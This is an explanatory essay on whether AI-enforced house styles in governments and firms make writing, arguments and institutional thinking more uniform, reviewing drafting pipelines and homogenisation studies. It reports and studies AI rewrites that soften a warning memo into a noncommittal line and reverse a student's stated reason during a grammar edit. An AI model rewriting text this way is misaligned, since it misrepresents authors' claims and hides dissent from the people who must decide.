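# Does AI-enforced house style narrow what institutions think as well as how they write?

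## What does it mean to enforce a writing style with AI, and how could that narrow thinking?

A house style is the set of rules an organisation sets for the wording and layout of its documents. Newspapers, ministries and companies have had such rules for more than a century, and human editors applied them for most of that time. Many house styles now ask for plain language, meaning writing that its intended readers can find, understand and use. According to *Requirements for plain writing*, the Plain Writing Act requires every US executive branch agency to write all new or substantially revised documents in plain language and to report on its compliance each year.

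Organisations have begun to hand this editing to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, edit and summarise. In Gallup's US survey for the second quarter of 2026, 47% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that writing and editing was the most common use, at 51% of those who use AI at work. A model can apply a style guide to every memo and email, which no team of editors could do. The worry is that documents that sound alike may also come to make the same points with the same confidence, and that disagreements may drop out before anyone with the power to act has read them.

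### How a drafting pipeline works

A drafting pipeline is the fixed series of steps a document goes through before its readers see it, including any AI rewriting or checking. The US state of Georgia's *Better AI Output Starts with Better AI Input* (2026) sets out an unusually complete example as optional guidance for state agencies.

Enforcing a house style with AI begins with reference files. The State of Georgia's sample *Agency Style Guide* calls for a calm, helpful and factual tone, short paragraphs and direct sentences. Its companion file, *Plain Language Requirements*, limits most sentences to 20 words and sets a reading level of sixth to eighth grade, roughly ages 11 to 14. Someone then writes a system prompt, the standing instruction that the model receives with every request. Georgia's sample prompt tells the model to use approved terms, avoid unapproved ones and mark factual claims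 for expert review. The writer adds a prompt for the particular task, the model returns a draft, and a person approves it. The reader sees only the final version unless somebody attaches the first draft.

Much depends on that approval step. The State of Georgia warns agencies about "drift", meaning output that is consistently plausible but wrong in ways that are easy to miss, and advises them to have someone who knows the work well enough to notice it review each draft. Neither a spelling check nor an approver who sees only the polished text will find drift.

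Some pipelines check the text and leave the rewriting to its author. On Microsoft Learn, the company's public documentation site, a contributor submits a change, automated tests run on it, the contributor signs off and a reviewer merges it, according to Microsoft. According to a guide by the contractor Waypoint Ventures, a program called Acrolinx also scores each file for spelling, sentence length, word choice and active voice, and all Learn content must score at least 80. This compulsory check puts at least as much pressure on wording as a rewriting pipeline does. But authors make every change by hand, so they are more able to notice when a shorter sentence claims something different.

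### Three deployments

The Welsh Government's Data Science Unit has documented its pipeline in the most detail. Welsh Government's *Dylun*, a record published in July 2025, lists ten steps for redrafting web pages before publication. An official drafts a page, and the model simplifies and restructures it. The official checks that no information has been lost or changed, and sees reading-grade scores for the text before and after. Pattern-matching software then suggests corrections from the Welsh style guide, and a professional content designer edits and approves the page. Officials may reject any of the machine's suggestions, but the designer's review is mandatory. The tool was still in development then, though a Welsh Government written statement includes a plan to deploy an AI content design tool for others to use.

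Dylun would also change the order of review. Under the old process, senior officials approved a draft before content designers edited it, which often led to late changes and a second approval. With Dylun, the model edits first, which saves time and means that the senior official approves a text the model has already reworked. *How Generative Artificial Intelligence can help make online content easier to read* (Joe, 2025) reports that the reading grade fell in seven of eight examples in the team's own tests, but content designers found that the model sometimes lost the logical flow or disregarded the Welsh style guide. Joe, a member of the unit, also points out that the model cannot ask the author a question, as a human editor would.

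The UK's central government already uses an equivalent tool routinely. The Cabinet Office's *Assist*, a record last updated in October 2025, describes a drafting and reviewing assistant open to about 6,500 government communicators, with more than 50 ready-made prompts and an optional library of official standards. According to Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI*, communicators in hundreds of departments and organisations use it daily, partly to check their work against government standards. The Cabinet Office requires a training course before access but does not list using the tool as compulsory. It does require all communicators to apply its standards to first drafts, and Assist gives them an easy way to comply because, the Cabinet Office promises, its output follows those standards automatically.

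The consulting firm McKinsey has gone furthest towards a single corporate voice. In a January interview (McKinsey, 2025), senior partner Erik Roth described a "Tone of Voice" agent that rewrites any prose to the firm's standard, and singled out the help it gives people whose first language is not English. It was the most used agent in a test group of about 2,500 staff. By June, Fortune (2025) reported that employees could use it to get the tone of their reports right. Roth did not call the agent compulsory, but he said that he opens every team meeting by asking whether people have consulted the firm's AI platform, and that the platform now features in a quarterly risk assessment that all staff must complete.

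### One memo on its way through

Suppose an engineer reviewing a water plant writes, "I think the pump will fail within a year, and I would not sign this off." An AI tool rewrites the memo in a calm house style, and the plant's manager reads, "Some reliability considerations remain."

The rewrite changes the memo's wording, dropping the first person and any mention of the pump. It also weakens the claim. The engineer made a dated forecast that a year's operation will prove right or wrong, whereas no event could refute "some considerations remain". Finally, it changes the stance, which is the position a text takes on a question and how strongly it takes it. The engineer refused approval, but the rewritten memo takes no position, so the manager can sign it without overruling anyone or even knowing that the engineer objected.

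These changes can happen separately. One of the Welsh tests turned "carbon monoxide is a silent killer" into a statement that the gas is dangerous, that people cannot see or smell it, and that it can be deadly. The wording is quite different and the claim is perhaps slightly weaker, but the warning remains, and the reader now learns why the gas is "silent". Conversely, replacing "and I would not sign this off" with "but I would sign this off" at the end of the engineer's sentence keeps nearly all the words but reverses the stance.

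The damage to the memo probably came from guidance on tone, not from plain language. The engineer's original, "I think the pump will fail within a year. I would not sign this off", meets every one of Georgia's sentence rules and scores at about grade 3 on the Flesch-Kincaid readability formula, while the bland rewrite scores at about grade 27. But Georgia's checklist also includes a question about whether any sentence might "confuse or alarm the reader unnecessarily", which makes sense for a public notice about office hours and is risky for a memo whose purpose is to alarm. Georgia's sample style guide, a separate file, has a line on flagging uncertainty, and a model that gave it due weight would keep the forecast. People also ask AI to soften their writing without being told to. In a June 2026 survey of 921 US workers, covered in Canadian HR Reporter's *'We're becoming statistically boring'*,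 37% reported using AI to soften or rephrase their tone.

### The five links in the worry

The pump memo is an illustration, and it tells us nothing about how often models do this. To get from a style rule to an institution that thinks less widely, five separate things would have to happen:

1. The rule makes prose alike. The technical word is homogenisation: texts by different people become more alike than they would have been without a shared influence.
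2. Content converges, so that the texts also contain fewer distinct ideas, arguments and pieces of evidence.
3. Writers' opinions move towards whatever the model tends to write.
4. Readers understand more, or less, than they would have from the originals.
5. The organisation considers fewer possibilities when it decides. Its epistemic diversity, the range of beliefs, evidence and ways of reasoning present in the group, has shrunk where it matters.

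Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review the evidence on language, perspective and reasoning separately and argue that models risk homogenizing all three. They explain that a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, which favors likely continuations over rare ones, and that people who read and reuse the output carry its patterns into their own writing. This is a good reason to expect narrowing beyond wording when a model composes from scratch, but a weaker one when it edits a finished argument, because the author has already supplied the ideas. The Welsh tool, for instance, only reworks text that an official has written.

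Prose can become uniform without its content converging, and content can converge without changing what people think. Weather bulletins use almost identical phrasing every day to report entirely different weather. An engineer still thinks the pump will fail after the memo has been reduced to "some reliability considerations remain". Better comprehension might not help either, because a manager can understand that phrase without learning that the engineer expects a failure. But a common plain style could widen what an organisation considers if it lets managers follow objections that specialists used to bury in jargon.

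The links also don't form a strict sequence. The plant's management misses a possibility even though the engineer's opinion hasn't changed, because the possibility is lost between the writer and the reader. Studies that look only for changes in writers' views would not detect this loss.

### How researchers measure sameness and stance

To compare many texts, researchers usually convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then score how alike two embeddings are with cosine similarity, where 1 means they point the same way. The score is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for two. If *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24, each length is 5, and the score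 is 24/25, or 0.96. The average score over all pairs measures how alike the texts in a collection are. A higher average with AI editing than without it is evidence of homogenisation.

The similarity score mixes topic, vocabulary and claim. Two memos about the same pump will score as similar whatever they recommend, and adding a single "not" may barely change the score. This matters because the Welsh Government lists BERTScore, which compares two texts by the embeddings of their words, among its checks that a redraft has preserved the meaning. It sensibly also has a person compare the redraft with the original.

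Stance ratings fill part of that gap. Human raters, or a second model, place each text on a scale, say from −3 for firm opposition to +3 for firm support, ideally without knowing which version came from the AI. Researchers can then use the average to see whether texts have moved to one side, and the spread to see whether the extremes have vanished. The engineer's memo would score about −3 and its rewrite close to 0. Ratings depend on the raters, so a careful study also reports how much they agree.

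### Why voluntary use is an imperfect guide

Most of the evidence concerns people who chose to use AI, or who took part in a short experiment and could ignore the AI's suggestions. Surveys differ on how common compulsion is. In a September 2025 survey of 1,295 companies, 58% said they require a certain number of employees to use AI, according to IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026). Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* puts the share of workers under such a requirement at only 6%, based on 2,078 US workers. These figures could both be roughly right, because a company counts towards the first even if it requires only some of its staff to use AI. But both come from commercial surveys, and neither isolates compulsory rewriting into a house style. Rules can also discourage AI style. The software company Clay adopted a writing policy after a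 rise in documents that were hard to read and full of AI mannerisms, as Alpert (2026) explains in *Why Clay Has an AI Writing Policy*.

Evidence from voluntary use may overstate the effect of mandatory use. People who choose a tool probably trust it more and accept more of its suggestions, and they may use it to find ideas as well as tidy sentences. A reluctant engineer who must run a memo through the house tool may restore the original wording.

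There are also reasons to think that evidence from voluntary use understates the effect, and they seem the weightier ones for dissent, meaning disagreement with a group's prevailing view, stated where the group can take it into account. A volunteer can leave the AI out of the document that matters, as someone refusing to approve a pump might well do, but compulsion removes that option. Compulsion also brings in different people. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) found that adoption follows the organisational hierarchy, using data on more than 30,000 US employees. In the survey that Canadian HR Reporter covered, 52% of senior leaders used AI for work messages several times a day, against 22% of staff without managerial roles. Today's volunteers are therefore disproportionately people whose objections colleagues would hear anyway. A universal rule would add the junior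 staff, who have less standing to insist on their own wording.

Suppose AI rewriting makes documents resemble each other but brings them no closer to documents that skipped the tool. If an organisation rewrites half of its documents, only about a quarter of all possible pairs consist of two rewritten documents. A field study there would measure only about a quarter of the rise in average similarity that a mandate would bring, because under a mandate every pair would consist of two rewritten documents.

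### Newspeak, and what language does to thought

The strongest version of the worry comes from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which the ruling party cuts down the vocabulary of its official language, Newspeak, until a heretical idea becomes unthinkable. The word "free" survives only in statements such as that a dog is free from lice. People who cite the book tend to leave out Orwell's qualification that the scheme would work "at least so far as thought is dependent on words".

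Research suggests that words help people notice and remember things, but do not appear to set the limits of what people can think. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Jonathan Winawer and colleagues found in 2007 that Russian speakers were quicker to tell two blues apart when the shades fell on either side of that boundary. The advantage vanished when they had to rehearse a string of digits at the same time. In a 2008 study, Michael Frank and colleagues found that speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with no words for exact numbers, could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but were less accurate when they had to remember the quantity. Yet people who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage can often still do arithmetic and solve logical problems, as Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson emphasised in a 2024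 review.

An AI-enforced house style is much milder than Newspeak because it leaves the writer's vocabulary alone, but it may still affect habits. In the same 2026 survey, 30% of workers said they now write shorter, cleaner sentences even without AI, though that is a self-reported change of style and hardly a loss of ideas.

An organisation can more easily control which words reach other people, and it does not need AI to do so. In October 2026 the US State Department sent a cable ordering its staff to use the term "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Diplomats can still doubt that the term fits, but they lose the easiest way to signal that doubt, which is to keep using the old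 term.

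## How much more alike does AI-edited prose become?

When a language model rewrites a set of documents, their style usually becomes more alike. How much depends on the model, the instruction and the kind of text. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues ran the largest test of this, on more than 880,000 texts, in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They had models rewrite older texts, tracked three kinds of writing as people took up AI, and checked how many clues to an author's identity survived the editing.

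### What the writing-complexity score measures

The main results are based on a score that averages five measures of each text. Four concern vocabulary: the chance that two words picked at random are the same, how unpredictable the word choice is, the ratio of different words to total words, and how many words occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words, which grows as sentences become more complex. The score does not measure tone, layout or what a text claims.

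The researchers then calculate the variance of these scores across many texts, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose five memos score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The mean is 50, the squared distances are 100, 25, 0, 25 and 100, and the variance is 50. If AI editing halves the variance to 25, the memos might score about 43, 46.5, 50, 53.5 and 57. The gap between the simplest and most complex memos would shrink from 20 points to 14. A 21% fall in variance would leave a gap of about 18. The main finding, a 21 to 50% fall in variance, therefore means that texts sit roughly 11 to 29% closer to the average, which makes them noticeably more uniform but far from identical.

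### Three models rewrite two thousand old texts

For the controlled study, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 short stories from a Reddit forum and 1,000 abstracts from arXiv, a site where scientists post their papers, all written before ChatGPT existed. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 each rewrite the texts under two instructions, one to rephrase the text and one to fix its syntax and grammar. The changes in variance below come from the figures they report.

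| Model and instruction | arXiv abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, fix grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, fix grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3, fix grammar | +23% (borderline) | −24% |

Ten of the twelve changes are statistically significant reductions, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. The rise at the bottom comes from Llama 3, which made the abstracts more varied when it corrected their grammar but less varied when it rephrased them. That rise is just short of significance in the main test but significant in a second check by the same team, which resamples the data.

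The team also tried twelve instructions with GPT-3.5. One of them, to rewrite in "clear and straightforward language", comes close to a plain-language house style. It cut variance by 32% for the abstracts, 27% for the Reddit stories and 60% for speeches in the US Congress, but raised it by 14% for Facebook posts. Sourati and colleagues describe the effect as insensitive to the exact prompt, which is too strong given results like these. An institution that adopts one model and one instruction could see an effect far from the average.

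This experiment resembles a mandate more than ordinary voluntary use because every text goes through the same model, but it gives authors no chance to change the result. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) reports that people who made more and longer edits to AI-written text brought it closer to their own style, though the correlations were modest (0.31 for the number of edits and 0.21 for their length). The table therefore describes a drafting process in which authors approve whatever the model returns.

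The chat models that Sourati and colleagues used are also old. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer models trained to follow instructions use a narrower range of words and grammar than older models without that training. This is only weak evidence that the effects are stronger today, because Sourati and colleagues' models had already had such training.

### What happened on Reddit, Patch and arXiv

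In the field study, the researchers tested whether published writing narrowed in the same way. They analyzed 318,490 Reddit stories and 80,238 arXiv abstracts up to November 2024, and 379,583 articles up to November 2023 from Patch, a network of local US news sites. For each source, they estimated the trend in variance before ChatGPT's launch, any sudden shift at launch, and any change in the trend afterwards.

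The arXiv abstracts were already becoming more alike before ChatGPT launched. Their variability did not drop suddenly at the launch, but it then fell at nearly three times the earlier rate. On Reddit, variability had no clear earlier trend and did not drop at the launch, but it declined steadily afterward. Patch had been growing slightly more varied, then its variability dropped sharply at the launch and kept falling, though that later decline is only just significant (p = 0.049). In their discussion, Sourati and colleagues describe a sharp drop in variability when ChatGPT arrived, but this happened only on Patch.

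They also tested whether a rise in AI use helps predict a fall in variance in later months, beyond what past variance predicts. It does for arXiv and Reddit, but the result for Patch was not significant. This kind of test can't exclude a third cause, such as a change in who was posting.

To estimate AI use, the team ran a detector called Binoculars, which flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. In benchmarks it catches more than 95% of AI-written text and wrongly flags under 1% of human text. Nobody has systematically evaluated it on text that a person wrote and a model then edited, which is what a house-style pipeline produces. The team measured the falls in variance without the detector but relied on it to link them to AI.

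### Do editors hold the effect back?

Sourati and colleagues chose Patch because it is "less regulated" than larger outlets, with nearly 20,000 contributors and no unified organisational standard. It is also the only source where variance dropped at once. Both facts count against their suggestion that professional editing and institutional standards may have buffered Patch against AI. If such standards did protect it, an organisation with strong editors would have less to worry about.

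The test for a link between AI use and variance at Patch found none, probably because the test was weak. The data end a year after ChatGPT's launch, and the test looked back 20 months in series only 71 months long, so it would have detected only a strong relationship.

Newsroom standards do not keep AI out. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tracked ten veteran reporters and found detectable AI use in none of their articles before ChatGPT and in 40% in 2025. The researchers chose those ten because a detector had flagged several of their recent articles, so the figure is weak evidence about reporters in general. The New York Times provides better evidence that newsroom standards limit AI's effect on prose, since its writing changed little over the period that *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* covers. Strong editing could explain that, but so could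 journalists rarely using AI to write.

### Losing the author's fingerprints

A house style hides who wrote a document, partly on purpose, and AI editing does the same. Sourati and colleagues gathered texts by people whose personality, moral values, age, sex or political party they knew from separate records. They trained classifiers to guess these traits from the original texts, then tested them on AI-rewritten versions. The classifiers' scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell by about 0.06 on average.

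This loss is larger than it looks because the classifiers were never far above guessing. For political party, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where guessing gets 0.49, so rewriting removed about two-fifths of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. For age group, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, where guessing gets 0.24, which removed about four-fifths of the advantage. After rewriting, the classifiers also more often misclassified authors as Democrats, older or male. A classifier trained on AI-edited text might recover some of the lost performance.

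In the third study, the team examined which word habits no longer gave clues about the writer after rewriting. Women in Congress used more negative-emotion words than men did, and rewriting nearly erased that difference. The link between neuroticism and negative-emotion words remained intact. Some of the reported losses are very small. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, but that was enough to make it no longer statistically significant.

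Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists recruitment and mental healthcare among the fields where assessments based on language could become less reliable. Inside an organisation, a manager can no longer tell from its style that a worried memo came from the engineer who never exaggerates. But readers also lose the cues that might have led them to discount a junior colleague or someone writing in a second language.

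### Forty-four years of conference papers

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, saying their results contradict the claim that diversity is shrinking. They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They did not use AI detectors, which are unreliable on non-standard English; OpenAI withdrew its own because of low accuracy. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, vocabulary within papers became almost 19% more varied after adjusting for length, and sentence rhythm stayed as irregular as before. The prose also became denser and harder to read.

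Kosch and colleagues mainly measured the range of words within each paper, while Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts differ from each other. Suppose one paper uses 400 different words per thousand and another uses 600, and AI editing raises these to 620 and 640. Both vocabularies have widened, but the gap between them has shrunk from 200 words to 20. In the field data from Reddit, Patch and arXiv, average scores on the complexity measures likewise rose after ChatGPT's launch while their variance fell.

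AI editing does not always widen vocabulary. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), which covers 37,000 papers on language technology and 3,000 AI-edited passages, reports lower lexical diversity in AI-modified text than in human text.

One of the CHI tests compares papers with each other. The team drew 25 papers from each year and measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of them. That share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT, and it disappeared in the year when AI use was probably most common. On this measure, there is little sign that AI has made CHI papers more alike.

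Words in CHI papers also began to get longer around 2021, the year the conference dropped its page limits, and Kosch and colleagues think AI sped up an existing drift. Some words associated with AI have come and gone quickly. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and was back at 0.06 by 2026, while "underscore" kept climbing. The researchers think newer models stopped producing some of the words best known as signs of AI. A study of which words a model favours can therefore be out of date within two years.

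### News, press releases and analysts' reports

Journalists in many languages are picking up the same vocabulary. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a version of GPT-4.1 finish sentences from real news stories to identify the words it overuses. The top 20 in each language became 15% more common in news on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while comparable ordinary words became 4.5% less common. In eight languages, however, the overused words became less common.

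Using more of the same words doesn't necessarily make articles more similar. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared about 30,000 articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024 in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*. Words typical of AI rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the text. Of three measures of lexical diversity, two stayed within normal variation and one rose. But these measures describe variety within each article, so, like most of the CHI results, they could miss articles becoming more like one another.

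*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) covers nearly 150,000 press releases from the US Congress. Their use of the em dash, which models favour, rose across the board in 2025, not when ChatGPT came out. Em dashes are not proof that a particular writer used AI, and new staff or a new political climate could also have changed the style. One explanation is that models became good enough for routine official work only in 2025. If so, field data that end in 2023 or 2024, such as those of Sourati and colleagues, miss most of the change in institutions.

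*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studies the setting closest to a corporate pipeline. After FactSet, a data platform for financial analysts, added AI to its service, reports prepared with the platform showed a stronger AI writing style. The researchers could see who used FactSet but not what each analyst asked the AI to do. Still, analysts got the AI through software they already relied on, as most staff would with a compulsory house tool.

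### How much had house styles already removed?

The relevant baseline for an institution is the prose it already publishes, but most of this research uses a different one. Sourati and colleagues deliberately chose sources without a uniform style. By contrast, Karlgren's *Stylistic Variation in an Information Retrieval Experiment* describes the Wall Street Journal as text whose writers presumably follow the expected norms, with professional editors correcting the rest.

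If human editors applying a house style had already reduced the variance of the five memos from 50 to 20, an AI tool that removed 30% of what was left would lower it by 6, to 14. The same tool would have lowered the variance of the unedited memos by 15. The figure of 20 is invented, because none of these studies compares an AI editor with a human one working from the same style guide.

The closest available measurement concerns earlier writing software. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to guess authors' native language, or variety of English, from the abstracts of research papers. One classifier was right 73% of the time for papers up to 2015, 65% for 2016–2022 and 63% for 2023–2025. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, around the time that good machine translation spread, and the later decline is too small to distinguish from chance. The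 researchers suspect that writing tools had for years been correcting the habits that identified Japanese and Korean authors.

GPT-4o and two smaller models then rewrote the same abstracts, and the classifiers' scores fell by 0.15 to 0.35, more than they had fallen over the whole period. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, one classifier recognised only 11% of the British ones, down from 56%, and labelled more abstracts of all kinds as American. AI editing can therefore make prose more alike even when it has already lost much of its variety.

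Utami and Sasano call this an upper bound, since real authors use AI selectively. Selective use may change prose much less than compulsory use does. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) reports a shift towards American style of only 0.2 to 0.5%, depending on the field, in papers by authors outside the United States who appear to have used AI. An organisation that sends every document through one model removes that selectivity, so its result is likely to be nearer the upper bound unless its authors put their own wording back.

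The effect will also differ between documents. Editors have worked on a ministry's published web pages for years, so a new tool has less variety left to remove. They have rarely touched its internal memos and emails, so a compulsory tool would change those most.

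## Do ideas and arguments converge along with the wording?

Ideas and arguments become more alike when people use language models, but the effect is much stronger when the model supplies the content than when it corrects a finished text. Light editing keeps most of the content but can drop an objection or reverse a reason, and the similarity scores researchers use to check for lost meaning are poor at detecting either change.

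### Three models revise 86 student essays

The most direct test of AI editing uses essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in a piece meant for a local newspaper, received comments from a human expert and wrote a second draft. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could then compare each model's revision with the one the author had made without AI. They asked the models for five kinds of edit:

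| Kind of edit | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Develop the essay's ideas in more detail and depth |

Abdulhai and colleagues turned every draft into an embedding and plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map, with an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' own revisions are short and point in many directions, while those for the models' revisions are mostly long and point the same way, whichever model did the editing. The models' revisions end up in a part of the map that contains no student essays. The team concludes that the models pull varied arguments towards a shared position, which here is support for self-driving cars.

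Their examples show how such a pull can change an argument. One student favoured self-driving cars but listed four objections in the opening paragraph, including that the cars would hurt other parts of the economy and could not handle every decision. In a general revision, GPT-5 mini kept the conclusion but reduced the four objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. Someone rating stance would score the two versions about the same, but a reader of the second learns much less about why people object.

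Another student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready" because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". While revising for grammar, Claude deleted "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new reason supports the opposite conclusion, yet the edited essay still concludes that America is not ready.

Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently change an author's conclusion even in light edits, but they give examples and no count. Their evidence on light edits is also weaker than it sounds. They describe the minimal edit as making only necessary corrections, but the instruction told the models to rewrite the essay. Claude replaced more vocabulary under that instruction than under the general one. Its minimal edits scored 0.57 and its general edits 0.48 on a scale where 0 means that two texts use the same words equally often. The students' own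 revisions scored 0.2 to 0.3.

The grammar instruction had much smaller effects. Without the expert's comments, it moved the essays by 0.04 on the map for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 for the "minimal" rewrites. Adding the comments roughly tripled the shifts from grammar edits. Many of the comments concerned claims, evidence and reasoning, so the models probably acted on those as well as on the grammar. An organisation that gives its tool only a style guide should therefore expect smaller changes in content than one that also gives it reviewers' comments or a list of approved messages.

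If the embeddings of all the essays move equally far in the same direction, the distances between them don't change, but their cosine similarity can still rise. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Adding (5, 5) to both gives (8, 9) and (9, 8), which are just as far apart but have a cosine similarity of 144/145, or 0.99. Researchers who rely on average cosine similarity could therefore report that ideas have converged when the texts have only taken on the same tone. Even the models' "minimal" edits changed the tone, cutting pronouns by 31 to 56% and raising the use of adjectives by 40 to 87%.

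Like the rewriting experiment by Sourati and colleagues, this one resembles compulsory use more than voluntary use. But it covers a single topic, and newer models have since replaced the small, fast ones it used.

### Why a reversed claim can still score 0.95

Sourati and colleagues' own rewriting experiment led them to the more reassuring conclusion that models make style more uniform while preserving meaning. They measured the cosine similarity between each original and its rewritten version and found that 87% of the scores were above 0.95. The press release on Nature Asia repeats their conclusion.

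The two results conflict less than they seem to. Four of Sourati and colleagues' twelve instructions told the model to preserve the meaning or not to add or remove content, and none came with comments on the argument. Many of their texts were stories, research abstracts or personal essays, which often have no disputed conclusion to reverse. Abdulhai and colleagues used only opinion pieces, and two of their five instructions asked the models to write new material.

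The two teams' figures are also closer than they look. Embeddings usually have a length of 1, in which case the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.95 is then a distance of about 0.32. The "minimal" rewrites in the student experiment moved essays by 0.23 to 0.35 on the map, and a flat map can only understate distances. The teams used different embedding models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a score that one team takes as proof of preserved meaning may correspond to a move that the other considers large.

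The size of the measured shift depends a good deal on the embedding model. Abdulhai and colleagues measured a shift of 0.013 from GPT-5 mini's grammar edits with one embedding model and 0.051 with another. Sourati and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which tends to give even unrelated English texts a similarity of about 0.7 or more. If 0.7 is the practical floor, a score of 0.95 is about five-sixths of the way from unrelated to identical. Their study had no comparison group for interpreting such a score, because it treated each original as its own baseline. The similarity between a first draft and its author's own revision would have been a useful comparison.

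A text can also keep a high similarity score when its claim is reversed. For example, "Engineers have confirmed that pump four is safe to run" has ten different words, and "Engineers have not confirmed that pump four is safe to run" has the same ten plus "not". If a simple embedding just counts how often each word occurs, the cosine similarity of the two sentences is 10/√(10 × 11), or about 0.953. In a memo of 200 different words, adding "not" would leave the score at about 0.998. The embeddings in these studies also reflect context and word order, but they too represent a whole text, so one small word may still have little effect on the score.

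Sourati and colleagues backed up their scores with human judgement. Four members of the team compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewritten versions and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3 for similarity of information. That is good evidence that the models usually keep the plot of a story, but the sample is too small to rule out rare errors. If 5% of rewrites changed an important claim, a sample of 20 would include none of them more than a third of the time. A similarity threshold in a drafting pipeline would miss such errors too, so the Welsh Government's extra check by a person matters.

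### Better connected arguments, but not always deeper ones

Embeddings reduce a whole text to one position, so they can't show which parts of an argument have become more alike. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, scored the parts separately. They took 1,375 student essays, some explaining the advantages of limiting car use and others arguing about the US Electoral College, and had GPT-5 mini rewrite each one three times, with a different instruction each time. GPT-5 then scored every version on several features of its argument. The table gives the change in the variance of these scores, so a negative number means the scores moved closer together.

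| Feature | "Improve the essay" | Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | Rewrite in its own way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% (not significant) | +46% |
| Movement between general claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

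The logical connections became almost uniform. Under the first instruction, the average score for the weakest third of essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while the average for the strongest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Much of this convergence is welcome, because wandering essays don't help readers, but the loss of original structure is harder to defend. The model moved the 34 most original essays towards a standard template, and their average originality score fell from 2.86 to 2.05.

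Depth of argument depended on the instruction. A vague request to improve the essay made depth scores more alike, whereas a request for stronger arguments and counterarguments raised the average score and spread the scores out. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenisation comes from how people use AI and isn't built into the technology. That conclusion is too strong, because logical connections and structure converged under all three instructions.

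The viewpoint score measures how many viewpoints each essay contains and how well the writer combines them, not whether different essays contain different ones. If a model added the same counterargument to all 1,375 essays, each essay would gain a viewpoint, but the essays would become more alike. The increase in the score may also be inflated, because the scores come from a model closely related to the one that rewrote the essays, and language models tend to favour text like their own.

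In 2023, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He tested whether content converges as well as wording. They compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike in both vocabulary and content, mainly because of the text the model contributed. The sentences people wrote themselves remained as varied as before. This suggests that convergence of content depends on how much of the text a model writes. A house tool that only shortens sentences adds little text of its own, but one that fills gaps, adds context or writes the summary contributes the parts that busy readers are most likely to see.

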